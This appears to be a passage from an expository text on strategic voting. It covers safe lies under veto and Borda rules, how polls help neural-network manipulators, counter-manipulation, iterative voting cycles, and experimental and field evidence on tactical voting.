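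Under veto with 100 voters and four candidates, a voter can safely lie if she knows that 26 other ballots put her last choice last. For that candidate to win or tie, each of the other three would also need at least 26 last places, which would take at least 104 ballots. She can therefore use her veto against her least favorite of the other three. With ten candidates, 11 such ballots are enough.

For Borda, Hartman and colleagues prove only that the number lies between about n/m and n/2. They also have a sharper bound for rules that give more points to second-last place than to last, but for Borda it again comes to one half.

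These numbers are for the cases most favourable to the liar. Knowing 51 plurality ballots doesn't help if they show c in the lead. But a voter willing to take a small risk needs far less information. The voter in the poll example knew no individual ballot.

Hartman and colleagues suggest that a rule could eliminate safe lies by electing a random voter's first choice with some small probability. This works for plurality, where every effective lie changes the first choice. But a Borda voter who buries a rival still ranks her true favourite first, so the lie wouldn't hurt her in the random draw.

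### What a poll is worth in a small committee

Most polls report totals rather than individual ballots. To find out which totals help a voter who lies, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote strategically. Each network acted as a single voter in an election with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. It received the voter's utility for each candidate and one of six kinds of information about the election, and it produced a ranking to submit.

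Holliday and colleagues measured success by the average change in the voter's expected utility compared with truthful voting, divided by the utility difference between her best and worst candidates. Lies that left her worse off lowered the network's score. They compared eight rules, two of which, plurality and Borda, are scoring rules, and calculated what an ideal voter with full information would gain.

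Borda was highly manipulable even with limited information. Under two of the three voter models, networks could gain from manipulating all eight rules when given only which candidate in each pair a majority preferred, but the gains varied widely. Under Borda, knowing the sizes of the majorities, or just their order from smallest to largest, also helped. Exploiting Borda took smaller networks than exploiting more complicated rules.

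First-place totals were much less useful. With six candidates, they helped networks under plurality but hardly at all under any other rule. This fits the score vectors, because plurality counts only first places, while most Borda points come from lower positions. Under plurality, the candidates' order in the poll was about as useful as their exact totals.

One voter model draws each utility independently from the same uniform distribution, which makes all rankings equally likely, as under IC. A voter who knows only this should vote truthfully, as calculated above, so the networks' profits under this model come from the information they received. Profits were lowest in a two-dimensional spatial model.

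Even if lying often pays for a voter with full information, it may not pay for a voter who has only a poll. An ideal manipulator gains more under instant-runoff voting than under some of the other rules, but networks with limited information gained little under it. For Borda, the ideal gain and the networks' gain agree. As candidates were added, the ideal gain grew, but the networks fell further behind it.

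### When the other side lies too

In the earlier nine-voter Borda election, four voters could elect A2 by burying A1. Now add two voters who rank A3 first, A1 second and A2 third, and let the others respond. The rankings are:

- five voters: A1, A2, A3
- four voters: A2, A1, A3
- two voters: A3, A1, A2

| Who buries | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | **16** | 13 | 4 |
| The four bury A1 | 12 | **13** | 8 |
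| The four bury A1, two of the five bury A2 | **12** | 11 | 10 |
| The four bury A1, all five bury A2 | 12 | 8 | **13** |

If only the four lie, they elect their favourite. But if all nine lie, A3 wins, although those nine of the eleven voters rank it last.

The five would do better if two or three of them buried A2. One could at most force a tie, and four would let A3 tie for first place. So the five must anticipate the lie and agree on which of them will bury A2.

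The four can't know how the five will vote. Suppose they value A2 at 1, A1 at u and A3 at 0, and that all five bury A2 with probability q. If the four vote truthfully, A1 wins either way and they get u. If they bury A1, A2 wins with probability 1 − q and otherwise A3 wins, so they get 1 − q on average. Burying A1 is therefore better for them on average only if q < 1 − u. If they value A1 at 0.7, a 30 per cent chance that the five bury A2 is enough to remove any expected gain from lying.

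Plurality doesn't have this danger, since no ballot gives points to a candidate its voter wants to see lose. But the other side can still respond, and the IAC model shows how often it could do so successfully. Suppose a wins the truthful count without a majority, and let A, B and C be the first-place shares. Then b fails to beat a in a head-to-head majority vote with probability (½ − B)/C, and c fails with probability (½ − C)/B. We can integrate these in the same way as for the 29.17 per cent rate and add the elections in which a has a majority. The truthful winner is then the Condorcet winner in

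9/16 + 720 ∫ A(½ − B)(½ − C) = 119/144

of large three-candidate elections, or 82.6 per cent.

When the truthful winner, a, is also the Condorcet winner, the majority that prefers a to any given rival can defend a by voting for it together. Groups can manipulate 42 of every 144 profiles, but in 17 of those 42 the other voters could undo the manipulation. In the remaining 25, or 17.4 per cent of all profiles, a majority prefers another candidate to the truthful winner. The calculation assumes that both the manipulators and the voters opposing them coordinate.

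Demeze, Moyouwou and Pongou (2016), in *The Welfare Economics of Tactical Voting in Democracies*, ask how many voters gain once such responses end. They look at strong Nash equilibria, which are sets of ballots that no group can change to the benefit of all its members. In one of their examples, three of seven voters rank the candidates abc, two bca and two cba. If everyone votes truthfully under plurality, a wins with three votes. If the bca voters switch to c, c wins four to three, but this isn't an equilibrium because the abc and bca voters, five of the seven, all prefer b to c and could elect b. If the cba voters switch to b instead, b wins four to three and no group can improve on that.

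Here b is the Condorcet winner. Under plurality, a majority can replace any other winner, and if everybody votes for the Condorcet winner, no group that prefers someone else is large enough to change the result. So when a strong equilibrium under plurality changes the truthful result, at least half the voters gain. With three candidates, at most two thirds gain, because the truthful winner was the favourite of at least a third.

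Demeze and colleagues find the same limits, one half and two thirds, for Borda in large electorates. Under veto, the share can range from one third to all voters. In the earlier profile, where four voters all rank the candidates bac but veto elects a on a tie-break, all four would gain if b won. These limits don't apply when voters fail to reach an equilibrium, as when A3 wins the eleven-voter election.

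### Whether repeated replies come to rest

Committees sometimes vote by a show of hands and let members change their votes. In iterative voting, as Holliday and colleagues describe it, voters take turns changing their ballots after seeing the provisional winner, until nobody wants to make another change.

Under plurality, this process must end if the voters start truthfully, ties follow a fixed order, and each voter who moves switches to her favorite among the candidates her vote can elect. After every move, the winner has more votes than the previous winner, or the same number and a better place in the tie-breaking order. If one extra vote couldn't elect a candidate before a move, it can't do so later either, because the winner becomes harder to beat and no voter moves to a candidate her vote can't elect. So once a voter has moved to b, her vote can never elect anyone she prefers to b, and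 any further move must be to a candidate she likes less. With m candidates, she can move at most m − 1 times.

The voters have to move one at a time. In the seven-voter example, if the bca voters switch to c while the cba voters switch to b, the totals stay the same and a still wins. They could keep swapping indefinitely.

Under Borda, voters may keep changing their ballots in response to each other forever, even if they take turns. This can happen with just two voters, whose true rankings are bca and abc, when the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and ties are broken alphabetically.

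| Latest change | First voter's ballot | Second voter's ballot | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful start | bca | abc | 2 | 3 | 1 | b |
| Second voter buries b | bca | acb | 2 | 2 | 2 | a |
| First voter compromises on c | cba | acb | 2 | 1 | 3 | c |
| Second voter buries c | cba | abc | 2 | 2 | 2 | a |
| First voter returns to b | bca | abc | 2 | 3 | 1 | b |

The last line is the same as the first, so the cycle repeats. No other pair of ballots is stable either, because the first voter can elect b or c against any ballot from the second, and the second can elect a against any ballot from the first.

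A Borda voter can therefore have a profitable lie at every moment but no single lie worth settling on. The manipulation rate counts such an election because somebody could gain by lying if everyone else voted truthfully, but it can't be used to predict who wins.

### Do people take the opportunity?

Kube and Puppe tested this in Borda elections with 144 participants at the University of Bonn. Three players voted on four options, a to d, which gave 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Their preferences came from cash payments:

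- player A: abcd
- player B: bacd
- player C: cbad

If all three vote truthfully, b wins with 10 points to 9 for a and 8 for c. Player A can elect a by submitting adcb, and the totals are then 9 for a and 8 each for b and c. This raised A's payment by €1.50, from 9 to 14 thalers (the experiment's currency).

Only player A knew the others' preferences. In half of the sessions, A also saw their ballots before voting. The experimenters ran each version with two sets of payments, to test whether participants avoided lies that made the payments less equal.

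| What player A knew | Manipulated, first set of payments | Manipulated, second set |
|---|---|---|
| The others' preferences | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Their preferences and ballots | 50.0% | 52.4% |

When A saw the ballots, the percentages include only cases in which A had a profitable lie. Whether the payments were equal made no significant difference, but seeing the ballots at least tripled the manipulation rate.

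Lying was risky for player A. If player B swapped a and c, A's lie would elect c, which paid 3 thalers, whereas a truthful ballot would still elect b. The lie could therefore gain A five thalers or lose six, so it paid only if it was at least 1.2 times as likely to succeed as to elect c. The uninformed players voted untruthfully about a quarter of the time. If they did so independently, both of A's opponents were truthful in only 56 per cent of elections.

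Of the players who knew only the preferences, 47 per cent put b first instead of trying to elect a. Their ballots were untruthful too, but they protected b, the truthful winner, which then had 11 points to 8 each for a and c. Kube and Puppe call this satisficing, or settling for an acceptable result. A study that counted every untruthful ballot as manipulation would have greatly overstated how much there was.

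Kube and Puppe regard the 50 per cent as an upper limit for real elections, which are more complicated, but that may be too strong. Their participants played only three rounds, for small amounts, and didn't learn the results until the end. In *An experimental study of voting rules and polls in three-candidate elections*, groups voted repeatedly, and by the end of a series most votes were consistent with a single equilibrium. Plurality contests tended to come down to two candidates, while close three-way races often occurred under Borda.

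Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compared plurality, Borda and approval voting, in which voters may approve any number of candidates. Voters chose their best reply most often under plurality. They also voted truthfully most often under plurality, which is compatible because a truthful vote is often the best reply. Under Borda, voters departed from their true rankings most often, but without finding their best replies.

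The difficulty of the calculation also seems to matter. *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules* reports that rational-choice theory predicted individual votes very well in one-round elections but poorly in two-round ones, where the calculations are harder. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Voting under Time Pressure*, found that plurality voters were more truthful when they had to decide quickly. So finding the right lie takes some effort even under plurality, and a Borda voter has to work out a whole ranking.

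Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer voters' true preferences. Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe did this for the single-member plurality districts in a Japanese general election. They estimated that between 63 and 85 per cent of voters were strategic, meaning that they took into account the chance that their vote would decide the result. But only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of these strategic voters chose someone other than their favourite, because most had no better option than voting truthfully.
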